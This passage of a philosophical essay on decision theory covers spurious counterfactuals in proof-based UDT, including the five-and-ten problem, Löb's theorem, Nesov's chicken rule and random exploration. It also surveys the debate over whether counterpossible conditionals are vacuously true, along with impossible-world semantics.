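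The weak point is the arrow, which stands for a material conditional. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a universe where the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and an agent whose whole program is "return Low". They use proof-based UDT to identify the best action for this agent. Suppose UDT tries Med before High. PA easily proves that the agent does not return Med, so by the principle of explosion it also proves that if the agent returns Med, it gets 3. The search for a proof of the best outcome finds this one, and UDT outputs Med as the best action.

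The search would have selected the right action if it had tried High first, but only by luck. It can also select the worst action. If the agent's program is "return Med" and the search tries Low first, PA proves that returning Low yields a payoff of 3, so the search selects Low.

### The five-and-ten problem

An impossible action can also look worse than it should. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that can take a \$5 or \$10 bill and a universe that pays whatever the agent takes. Both are programs with access to each other's code.

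```
A():
    spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    take the 5 if some proof has x greater than y
    otherwise take the 10

U():
    run A and pay out the amount it takes
```

The agent takes the \$10 by default and switches to the \$5 only if it has proved that the \$5 pays more. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the \$5, even though its design seems sound.

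The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "PA proves $P$". Löb's theorem says that, for any sentence $P$,

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, if PA proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then PA proves $P$. This is surprising because "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" sounds like a harmless statement that PA is reliable, which one might expect PA to prove for every $P$. The theorem implies that PA can prove this statement only for sentences $P$ that it can also prove.

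Let $P$ be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof and the agent's search is long enough to reach it.
2. The agent finds a sentence of the right form with $x$ greater than $y$, so A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, so the material conditional "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true.
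5. So both halves of $P$ are true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs and some elementary logic, so PA can reproduce it. PA therefore proves that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

(Strictly, the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, because the agent doesn't search forever.)

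Everything the agent has proved is true. It can also prove, from the code of U, that if A() = 10 then U() = 10. Together with $P$, this implies that the agent does not take the \$10, which is correct, so further thought would not reveal an error. The agent leaves the \$10 because it has proved that taking it pays nothing, but it can prove this only because it leaves the \$10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of $P$ spurious, and use "spurious counterfactual" for the same failure in agents that don't rely on proofs.

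The example is a little contrived, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the program treats its two options differently. It takes the \$5 if it finds a proof in favor of doing so, and otherwise takes the \$10. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what both actions pay and take the action that pays more. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the \$10, because the true payoffs follow almost immediately from the code of U.

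But the shortest proof isn't always the right one. We could replace U with a universe that provably does the same thing but is much harder to analyze. A genuine proof of what each action yields would then be long, while a spurious proof could skip the analysis and stay short. A reader of Slepnev (2011), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, suggested ignoring a conditional if its shortest proof works by refuting the antecedent or proving the consequent. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by changing the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also gives a case where proof length is a poor guide.

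Uncertainty about the situation doesn't reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95 percent.

### How proof-based UDT avoids the error

The wiki entry *5-and-10* also describes a reversed version of the problem. An agent reasons that it will never take the \$5, so "I take the \$5" is false and implies any payoff at all, including an enormous one. It therefore takes the \$5. This is the same mistake as the one about Med, but here the agent acts on it, which makes its premise false. The agent can't make this mistake by proving the premise in PA, as long as PA proves only true statements. In the original problem, acting on the mistake makes the premise true.

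Proof-based UDT looks for the best outcomes first, so it could overrate an impossible action but not underrate it. When it analyzes its own options, A is the search itself, applied to the universe and to its own code. Soares and Fallenstein, following Benson-Tilsen (2014), *UDT with Known Search Order*, argue that it then gets the best outcome that Peano Arithmetic (PA) can prove it would get by taking one of its actions.

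1. Suppose that PA proves that the agent does not take some action $a$.
2. By explosion, PA also proves that if the agent takes $a$, it gets the best outcome on the list.
3. The search starts with the best outcome, so it stops during its first pass through the actions. It returns either $a$ or some action $b$ that it tried earlier.
4. It can't return $a$, because PA would then have proved something false.
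5. If it returns $b$, PA has proved that taking $b$ leads to the best outcome. The agent does take $b$, so it does get the best outcome.
6. The remaining possibility is that PA does not prove, of any action, that the agent avoids it. Then no proof that the search finds depends on refuting its antecedent, and the agent gets the best outcome for which there is a proof.

Soares and Fallenstein say that this follows from the consistency of PA, meaning that PA never proves a contradiction. Strictly, step 4 needs the stronger assumption that everything PA proves is true. The agent uses an oracle to learn which sentences have no proof, and PA cannot always prove that the oracle's answers are correct. The agent could therefore return $a$ even though PA cannot prove that it does, and in that case PA would have proved something false without being inconsistent. Slepnev corrected the same mistake in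 his own argument after a reader noticed it.

In the five-and-ten problem, the search first looks for a way to get \$10. Suppose it starts with the \$5 bill. PA can prove from the code of U that the \$5 bill pays 5, so it could prove that the bill pays 10 only by proving that the agent doesn't take it. Step 4 rules this out. The search then moves on to the \$10 bill, proves that it pays 10, and returns 10.

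If the agent tries the \$10 bill first, it succeeds immediately, and PA can verify this. PA then proves that the agent does not take the \$5, and hence both that the \$5 bill would pay 5 and that it would pay 10. These proofs do no harm because the search has already stopped, but they show that the agent can choose correctly without a correct view of the option it turned down. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post similarly noted that the argument guarantees that the agent receives the payoff it derived for the action it takes, but not that it would have received the other payoffs if it had acted differently.

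Proof-based UDT also has trouble in a world with chance events, because PA may not prove that any action leads to one particular outcome. The agent would then have to calculate expected payoffs conditional on A() = $a$, which again gives 0/0 for actions it doesn't take. PA may also be too weak to prove what an action leads to, which Soares and Fallenstein expect when other agents in the world are looking for proofs about what UDT will do.

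The agent can do badly even when it has all the proofs it needs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by Slepnev, between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate her perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human remembers that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, which it does. The agent takes her 9 as given and finds the best reply, although she wrote 9 only because she expected an agent of this kind to reply that way.

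The program that always returns Low is still a problem, since the argument above covers only agents that run this search on themselves. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it even makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" High: "Is a rock with the word 'Low' written on it an agent?" Even if the program isn't an agent and the question is meaningless for it, decision theorists also want to say that a CDT agent chooses badly in Newcomb's problem, which is also a claim about what would have happened if a program had returned something else. An account of the best action that works only for agents already using it can't support that criticism.

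### Acting against any proof of one's own action

An agent that doesn't start by looking for the best outcomes needs some other protection. Nesov proposed a rule that researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether there is any action that PA proves it will not take. If so, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

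Slepnev shows how this works in Newcomb's problem. PA proves from the code of the universe that taking one box pays \$1,000,000 and taking both pays \$1,000. If it also proved that taking one box pays \$42, the two payoffs would contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent does not take one box. The rule would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, each action has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box. The agent is still deterministic, but PA can't prove which action it takes.

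Benson-Tilsen asked whether anything less drastic would work, and considered an agent with no special rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that has a proof. He assumes that the real payoff depends only on the agent's action, and that PA can prove what it is. The agent's choice then depends only on the real payoffs and on which payoff it tries first for each action.

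Suppose in the five-and-ten problem the agent tries a payoff of 0 first for the \$10 bill and 5 first for the \$5 bill. If PA proved that the agent leaves the \$10, the agent would record 0 for the \$10 and 5 for the \$5, and so would leave the \$10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent leaves the \$10, and the agent takes the \$5. Benson-Tilsen proves that a search order guarantees the best result, whatever the real payoffs are, if and only if it starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. The agent would then record the highest possible payoff for any action it provably avoids, which has the same effect as Nesov's rule. Proof-based UDT gets this protection from its sorted list of outcomes.

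Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unattractive, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The natural equivalent is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal.

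The rule can also mislead the agent about its options. Consider a world where action $b$ always pays 2. Action $a$ pays 3, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take $a$, in which case it pays 1. PA does not prove this, because the rule would then make the agent take $a$, and PA would have proved something false. Action $a$ therefore appears to be the better choice, but the agent takes $b$ because PA proves that $a$ pays 1. To see why, suppose PA proved that $a$ pays 1. The agent would then prefer $b$, so it would take $a$ only if the rule made it do so. The rule applies to $a$ only if PA proves that the agent doesn't take $a$, and in that case $a$ would pay 1. By Löb's theorem, it follows that PA does prove that $a$ pays 1. Benson-Tilsen's result does not cover this world, because the payoffs depend on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does.

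One could also avoid Löb's theorem by reasoning about a substitute. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests that the agent should prove what utility would result if it were replaced by a modified agent that simply returns $a$ in the present situation. This solves the five-and-ten problem, because the modified agent does not search for proofs about itself. But the universe has to be a function that takes the agent as an input, so someone must already have separated the agent from the rest of the universe. A commenter observed that the proposal is essentially CDT's intervention. The proposal's author agreed that the agent would defect in some Prisoner's Dilemmas where the players can read each other's code. If the opponent cooperates only in response to the right kind of reasoning, it would defect against the substitute, which contains no such reasoning. The agent would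 therefore expect defection whatever it did.

### Learning from random exploration

An agent can also try its options and see what happens. In epsilon-exploration, it takes each action at random with some small probability ε. It then has real experience of every action and never has to divide by zero.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows why such experience matters. He considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and gets its expectations from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated market where traders bet on them. One very rich trader might bet that taking the \$10 will yield nothing. The agent believes the market and takes the \$5, so the bet is void and the trader gets its money back. The trader can make the same bet every round without ever being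 proved wrong. If the agent explores, it sometimes takes the \$10, and then the trader loses. Garrabrant's exploring agent learns to take the \$10 nearly all the time.

Exploration can be dangerous, because some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. It also works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that could predict this might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices. They suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which closely resembles Nesov's rule.

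The more serious problem is that an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it at random. Garrabrant changes the five-and-ten problem so that the agent also receives a large reward if a predictor expects it to take the \$5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. Suppose the reward is \$100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the \$5, and the predictor assigns 99 percent to the agent's usual action.

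| What the agent usually takes | Payoff for taking the \$5 | Payoff for taking the \$10 |
|---|---|---|
| The \$5 | 5 + 99 = \$104 | 10 + 99 = \$109 |
| The \$10 | 5 + 1 = \$6 | 10 + 1 = \$11 |

An agent that usually takes the \$5 gets \$104. When it explores by taking the \$10, it gets \$109 and learns that the \$10 is better. It switches to the \$10, the predictor notices, and the agent's usual payoff falls to \$11. Exploring now gives it only \$6, so it has no reason to switch back. The observations it makes while exploring are accurate, but they show what happens when it surprises the predictor. The agent has learned to choose as a CDT agent would, treating the prediction as fixed.

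In a more everyday example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone who explores in this way applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or might not think it worth punishing. But an applicant who stole regularly would not be hired.

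In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, what the agents learn depends on whether they explore together. If both usually cooperate and only one explores by defecting, it gets 3 instead of 2 and learns to defect. If they always explore together, both defect and get 1 each, so they learn to cooperate. When a reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested using random actions, he replied that the copies would need correlated randomness, which he thought unrealistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone would also have to decide which systems count as copies and should share the randomness.

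## Whether every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true

The proof-searching agents above go wrong because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent. Counterfactuals avoid this problem when the antecedent is false but possible. When the antecedent is impossible, however, the Stalnaker-Lewis account makes the counterfactual true whatever its consequent. Vacuists accept this result, while non-vacuists hold that some of these counterpossibles are false.

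### Deriving vacuism

$A > B$ means "if $A$ were the case, $B$ would be". On the closest-world account, $A > B$ is false only if $B$ fails in some possible world where $A$ holds. An impossible $A$ holds in no possible world, so $A > B$ is true for every $B$. Similarly, "every unicorn is gentle" is true in modern logic because there are no unicorns to serve as counterexamples.

Williamson argues in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that this result is hard to avoid, and not just an accident of how Stalnaker and Lewis filled a gap. Suppose the truth of $A > B$ depends only on which possible worlds make $A$ true and which of those also make $B$ true. If $A$ is impossible, there are no worlds of either sort, whatever $B$ is, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. One of them is $A > A$, which hardly anyone wants to call false, so they must all be true. Non-vacuists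 therefore have to deny that the truth of $A > B$ depends only on possible worlds, and most do so by adding impossible worlds.

Lewis also had an argument about counterlogicals in particular, which doesn't mention worlds. It has three premises:

1. $A > A$ is true for every $A$.
2. If $B$ logically implies $C$, then $A > B$ implies $A > C$. (Logicians call this closure.)
3. A contradiction logically implies everything.

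Let $A$ be a contradiction and $C$ any sentence. $A$ implies $C$, so by closure $A > A$ implies $A > C$. Since $A > A$ is true, $A > C$ is too. One could accept this argument and still hold that some conditionals about water being hydrogen peroxide are false, because no law of logic rules out water being hydrogen peroxide. This compromise is of little help to an FDT agent, because arithmetic refutes the antecedents the agent reasons from, and the agent needs arithmetic to work out their consequences.

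Williamson has a further reason to want vacuism. He defines a necessary truth as one that would hold whatever were the case, and hopes to use people's everyday skill with counterfactuals to explain how they know what is necessary. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, sets out how vacuism follows. If $A$ is impossible, not-$A$ is necessary, so not-$A$ would hold even if $A$ were the case. $A$ would hold too, and a contradiction entails everything, so by closure everything would hold if $A$ were the case.

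### Hobbes and the sick children

The best-known argument against vacuism uses a pair of conditionals from Daniel Nolan (1997). The first is that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, which seems false. The second is that if he had, they would not have cared, which seems true. Squaring the circle is mathematically impossible, so vacuism implies that both conditionals are true. If the first is really false, then vacuism is false.

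An argument against vacuism needs a false counterpossible. Schwarz, in *Counterfactuals and Counterexamples*, noticed that philosophers had often offered true ones instead, such as "if the axiom of choice were false, the cardinals wouldn't be linearly ordered". True examples can't refute the view that all counterpossibles are true. Philosophers offer such examples because they are informative as well as true, but Williamson replies that vacuism allows for this. Someone who wonders whether Plato was Socrates can learn that he wasn't when a person he trusts tells him that if Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5. Williamson also accepts "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5", but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing it, because a proof may use only what mathematicians have already established.

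### The cost in logic

Non-vacuists usually give up closure, the principle that if some things would be true under a supposition, whatever they entail would be true too. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French et al., 2017) rejects closure because it implies that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. Williamson thinks giving it up is a serious drawback, since people rely on closure whenever they develop a supposition step by step.

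Non-vacuists also tend to give up the rule that swapping two names for the same thing preserves truth. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would surely have hit Phosphorus. But "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" is trivially true, and replacing the second "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" gives "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus", which Berto and colleagues call false.

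They answer that both rules still hold whenever the antecedent is possible, given Nolan's principle that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. The rocket could have stayed on course, so the inference about it is safe. Williamson objects that it would be strange for a language to contain a conditional with one logic for possible antecedents and another for impossible ones, especially as speakers notice no difference when they move between the two. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of English, but it matters less for decision theory, where a designer could stipulate such a conditional for an agent to use.

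*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) reports a result by Rohan French that makes the logical disagreement look smaller. Any theorem of the vacuist's logic becomes a theorem of the non-vacuist's logic if each conditional in it is given the proviso that its antecedent is possible. "If $A$ were the case, $B$ would be" becomes "if $A$ is possible, then if $A$ were the case, $B$ would be". Non-vacuists can therefore keep everything the vacuist proves, in a longer form, and the remaining disagreement is about which of the two conditionals the English "if" expresses. The translation doesn't help an agent, because when $A$ is impossible, the proviso fails and the translated conditional is true whatever $B$ is.

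### A rule of thumb that misfires

Williamson admits that Nolan's sentence about the caring children seems false, but he explains this impression as a mistake. He says that to judge a counterfactual, people suppose the antecedent, work out what else to accept under that supposition, and give the conditional the same verdict as its consequent. As a result, once they accept $A > B$, they reject $A > \text{not-}B$. This is a good rule when $A$ is possible, which it usually is. In the Hobbes case, people imagine a man doing geometry in his room and children far away who know nothing of it, without considering whether the geometry could succeed.

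Williamson applies this to "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3". The conditional sounds false because consecutive numbers are never both multiples of 3. But 288 is 3 × 96, so if 3 divided 289 as well, it would divide the difference, which is 1, and therefore also 289 + 1. The supposition thus implies both that 290 is divisible by 3 and that it isn't, and people accept whichever conclusion they reach first. According to Williamson, non-vacuists mistake this difference in which conclusion is reached first for a difference in how close two impossible worlds are.

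Berto and colleagues call the rule ad hoc, which seems unfair, since Williamson cites psychological experiments in which people did treat such pairs of conditionals as inconsistent. Their examples are a more serious problem. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining". Williamson had already used pairs like this to argue that the rule is fallible on any view. But if we change the consequents to "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both conditionals seem false. The rule doesn't explain this, because people following it reject a conditional only after accepting its opposite. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023), in *Counterpossibles in science*, read a later version of Williamson's theory as letting people reject a conditional directly. That would help, but it still doesn't explain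 why someone would reject both "it is Tuesday" and "it is not Tuesday" under one supposition.

Torza argues that the rule also conflicts with Williamson's account of necessity. To judge it necessary that Hesperus is Phosphorus, people would have to accept that Hesperus would be Phosphorus whatever were the case, even if Hesperus were not Phosphorus. The rule makes them reject that last conditional, and likewise for every other necessary truth, so they would think that nothing is necessary. Torza suggests that people refuse to accept inconsistent statements only when the supposition is consistent. They could then judge counterpossibles correctly even if vacuism is true.

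However, this repair weakens Williamson's explanation of the Hobbes pair. The supposition that Hobbes squared the circle is inconsistent, so the repaired rule no longer requires rejecting the sentence about caring children. A vacuist could reply that people overlook the inconsistency. That is plausible for squaring the circle, but less so for an example from Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno (2013): if a shirt had been both red and non-red all over, it would have been green. That contradiction is obvious, and the conditional still sounds false.

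### Proofs by contradiction

Mathematicians often reason from impossible suppositions. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that $p$ is the largest and consider $p! + 1$, where $p!$ is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $p$. Dividing $p! + 1$ by any prime up to $p$ leaves a remainder of 1, so if $p$ were the largest prime, $p! + 1$ would be prime. But $p! + 1$ is larger than $p$, so if $p$ were the largest prime, $p! + 1$ would also be composite. Williamson regards these two conditionals as some of the best-supported counterpossibles. He thinks non-vacuists may have to call them false, because they evaluate a conditional with a hidden impossibility in its antecedent at worlds where the absurd consequences of that impossibility need not hold.

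Berto and colleagues reply that context determines which facts stay fixed. In a proof, everyone holds ordinary arithmetic fixed, so the conditionals about $p$ are true. In a discussion of whether there are only finitely many numbers, people might not hold fixed that every number has a successor. The same reply applies to another of Nolan's examples, in which somebody answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right" seems false. Williamson derives it by subtracting 1 repeatedly until he reaches 0 = 1, which makes having no right answers the same as having one. Berto and colleagues point out that this derivation holds the rules of subtraction fixed, and people have no reason to do that in an ordinary conversation about the mistake. Williamson is suspicious of this approach because anyone could escape any argument by saying that the context changed halfway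 through.

In his review of FDT, Schwarz argues against the theory by observing that mathematicians accept "if $A$ were the case, $B$ would be" whenever $B$ is derivable from $A$, even if $B$ is a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work this way, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square. The appeal to context may defend non-vacuism here without defending FDT, because an agent that multiplies payoffs by probabilities and adds them up is holding arithmetic fixed, much as a mathematician does in a proof.

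But mathematicians don't always treat impossible suppositions this way. *The counterpossibles of science* discusses an argument by Matthias Jenny (2018) that computability theory relies on some counterpossibles being false. No algorithm can decide which programs eventually halt, or which formulas of first-order logic are valid, meaning true under every interpretation. Computability theorists would still agree that if validity were decidable, halting would be too. But they would deny that if validity were decidable, truth in arithmetic would be.

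Both judgments rest on theorems about oracles. An oracle for validity gives the correct answer to every question about whether a formula is valid. A program that can consult one can decide whether any other program halts, by turning the question into one about validity, but it cannot decide every statement of arithmetic. These theorems don't suppose anything impossible, because the oracle's answers exist as a mathematical object even though no ordinary program can produce them. So a vacuist can accept the theorems and treat the counterfactuals as a loose way of stating them. Whether or not the vacuist is right, computability theorists can sort the conditionals because they have a precise relation between problems. FDT would need a comparable relation between an algorithm's output and everything else.

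### Theorems that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that there is some $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

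$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, lists some results that had assumed ETH. One is that if ETH is true, Clique, the problem of finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network, requires time exponential in the number of points.

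ETH is a mathematical statement, so it is necessarily false, and the counterfactual "if ETH were true, Clique would be hard" is a counterpossible. According to vacuism, both this counterfactual and "if ETH were true, Clique would be easy" are true. Each of the corresponding material conditionals can now be proved in one line from the refutation of ETH.

The original theorem is still nontrivial, because its proof never relied on ETH being false. Proofs of this kind are reductions, which show how to translate one problem into another, so that a fast enough algorithm for Clique would yield a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The translation works as well as it did before October, but the material conditional does not express it. The refutation removed a reason to think that Clique is hard.

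Some results in the field do not depend on a conjecture. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes 15 to 20 problems that are equivalent to 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious conjecture was that no algorithm solves 3SUM in substantially fewer than $n^2$ steps. Whether or not that conjecture is true, either all of these problems have a faster algorithm or none of them do.

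The ETH results therefore don't require non-vacuism. Someone who wants to say that ETH would have made Clique hard, and would not have made it easy, can point to the reduction and leave the truth of the counterfactuals open. To reason the same way, an agent would have to trust only those proofs about an action that don't depend on refuting the claim that it takes the action. Complexity theorists never had to separate useful proofs from spurious ones, because nobody could refute ETH when they proved their conditionals. An agent that can prove what it will do has to separate them, and as we saw, choosing the shortest proof is not a reliable way to do it.

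### An experiment with fractional rabbits

Philosophers had mostly relied on their own sense of which counterpossibles are false. McLoone and colleagues asked 86 biologists, half of whom had a doctorate in biology. They used the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $r$ its growth rate and $K$ the number of animals the habitat can support. The model treats $N$ as continuous, so it allows for fractions of a rabbit. Survey respondents read an explanation of the difference between breaking a law of nature and being metaphysically impossible, then judged which applied to fractional rabbits. Next they read two conditionals that began "If some population of rabbits satisfied the assumptions of the logistic equation". One concluded that the population would eventually equal $K$, and the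 other that it would eventually go extinct.

Fifty-one of the 76 people who gave a verdict on the conditional about reaching $K$ called it true, and 54 of the 68 who gave one on the conditional about extinction called it false. Those who explained their answers mostly appealed to the mathematics, and nobody gave the impossibility of the antecedent as a reason for calling either conditional true. McLoone and colleagues found no significant association between believing that fractional rabbits are metaphysically impossible and the verdict on the extinction conditional ($p = 0.33$).

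Many of the 25 who rejected the conditional about $K$ said that the population approaches $K$ without reaching it. McLoone and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding, but it is correct for any population that starts above zero but not at $K$. These respondents' reasoning was closer to the mathematics than the question was, which if anything supports the paper's claim about how biologists reason.

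The results are weaker evidence against vacuism itself. Everyone saw the conditionals in the same order, and 35 of the 69 people classified in the paper's analysis thought fractional rabbits metaphysically possible, so for them these were ordinary counterfactuals. Williamson's rule of thumb also predicts the verdict on extinction, as McLoone and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the rule can't be giving the wrong verdict here, because the biologists' mathematics was right. But the mathematics shows only that the population would *not* go extinct, and vacuists deny that this makes "it would go extinct" false when the antecedent is impossible.

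The antecedent is also mathematically consistent, since the equation has solutions. McLoone and colleagues say their account gives no guidance on antecedents that break the laws of logic or mathematics, the kind an FDT agent has to suppose.

### Choosing under either view

Suppose an agent's algorithm returns "one box", and the agent wants to know what it would get if the algorithm returned "two boxes". If vacuism is true, the agent would get \$1,000, and also \$1,001,000, and also nothing. True counterfactuals like these therefore give it no reason to prefer one action to another. The agent could accept the first payoff it derives, as Williamson thinks people do. But then its choice may depend on the order in which it looks for derivations, which is how Benson-Tilsen's agent came to leave the \$10 bill. A vacuist who wants to give the agent better advice has to tell it to suppose something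 possible, or to compare its actions by something other than the truth of counterlogicals.

Non-vacuism allows "if my algorithm returned *two boxes*, I would get \$1,001,000" to be false, but does not make it false. Berto and colleagues show that a counterpossible can be false by describing a model with one possible world and one impossible world, where the antecedent is true and the consequent is not. Their basic logic also permits a model in which both are true there. The philosopher Maciej Sendłak has proposed a more definite test. Serwis Naukowy UW's *Can elves and vampires have dark skin?* (2025) describes his account, on which real relations of dependence between states of affairs decide whether a counterfactual is true, even if its antecedent is impossible. To use this test, the agent would already have to know whether the contents of the opaque box depend on what its algorithm returns.

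Berto and colleagues let context determine what to hold fixed, which speakers in a conversation usually know. An agent in Newcomb's problem has to decide for itself whether to hold the prediction fixed, and CDT and FDT differ on whether it should.

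## Impossible worlds, changed meanings and coherent probabilities

A non-vacuist can call "if my algorithm returned *two boxes*, I would get \$1,001,000" false, but must still explain why it is false. Philosophers have mainly tried either adding worlds where impossible things happen, or keeping to possible worlds and letting the words in the conditional change their meaning. To test these approaches, let $\delta$ be the agent's decision algorithm, as before, and suppose that it outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem. Let $T$ be the sentence "my algorithm outputs *two boxes*", where "my algorithm" means $\delta$ itself, so $T$ is false in every possible world.

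### Worlds where anything can be true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Impossible Worlds* gives one common definition of an impossible world as a way things could not have been. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach*, holds that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. Someone who already thinks of a possible world as a complete and consistent set of sentences can accept this without believing in strange places, by also admitting sets that are incomplete or inconsistent.

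Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, set out a standard model. It has a set of worlds, some of them possible, and a selection function $\sigma$. Write $[A]$ for the set of worlds where $A$ is true. The selection function takes this set and a starting world $w$, and returns the members of the set that are closest to $w$. Then

$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \sigma([A], w) \subseteq [C]$$

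"If $A$ were the case, $C$ would be" is true when $C$ holds in all the closest worlds where $A$ holds. This is close to the Stalnaker-Lewis rule, except that $[A]$, the set of worlds where $A$ holds, can now contain impossible worlds, so the function has worlds to select even when $A$ is impossible.

At a possible world, "it is raining and it is Tuesday" is true exactly when both parts are true. At an impossible world, the model assigns a truth value to each sentence separately, as if the conjunction had no parts, so the whole sentence can be true while "it is raining" is false. Nolan thinks it would be a mistake to require impossible worlds to obey even a weak logic, because people can also suppose that the weak logic is wrong. Logicians have even studied a system, called S, in which "$A$, therefore $A$" is invalid, and they can discuss what would follow if S were correct.

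Because of this freedom, some inferences that look valid fail. Nolan asks us to suppose that only two things were the case: that a red rose existed and that a red apple existed. Then there would be a red rose, and there would be a red apple. But it would not be the case that some flower was the same color as some fruit, because that would be a third thing.

The freedom also means that the bare model places almost no constraint on which counterfactuals are true. Kocurek and Jerzak prove that for any set of counterfactuals, there is a model where those are true and all others are false. One model gives the FDT agent's payoff conditionals the truth values that FDT's proponents want, another gives them the values that CDT's proponents want, and a third makes an absurd consequence follow from $T$. To rule any of these out, we have to restrict $\sigma$, but Kocurek notes in *Hyperlogic* that even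 simple restrictions are controversial for counterlogicals. An obvious one is that $\sigma$ should select only worlds where the antecedent is true, which guarantees $A > A$. Yet Nolan has suggested "if nothing were true, nothing would be true" as a possible exception.

### Which impossible world is closest

Nolan compares worlds by their similarity to ours in relevant respects. The world where every proposition is true is extremely unlike ours. A world that differs only in that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer, so if he had done so, the sick children of South America still wouldn't have cared. Nolan adds that the world might be closer still if later mathematicians had also failed to prove that squaring the circle is impossible. Supposing something about Hobbes would then change what other people did centuries later. An agent that supposes $T$ needs to know whether to let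 the change spread to the predictor in the same way. Nolan thinks people judge relevant similarity better than they can explain it, and he doesn't try to explain it much further.

Jens Christian Bjerring argued in *On Counterpossibles* (2014) that this kind of semantics gives the wrong verdict on many counterpossibles if its impossible worlds are complete but obey no logic. For example, since truth values at these worlds are unconstrained, one of them agrees with the actual world about every sentence except $T$. In that world $T$ is true, but the agent still takes one box, the predictor still foresaw this, and the agent still gets \$1,000,000. If worlds are more similar the more sentences they agree about, no other world where $T$ is true is closer to the actual one. The agent would conclude that it gets \$1,000,000 whichever output it supposes, and would have no reason to prefer either.

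Possible worlds don't have this problem to the same degree, because changing one fact in a possible world logically requires changing others. Huang and Wen cite Bjerring for a remedy, which is to use impossible worlds closed under some nonclassical logic, so that at least some of the antecedent's consequences hold wherever it does.

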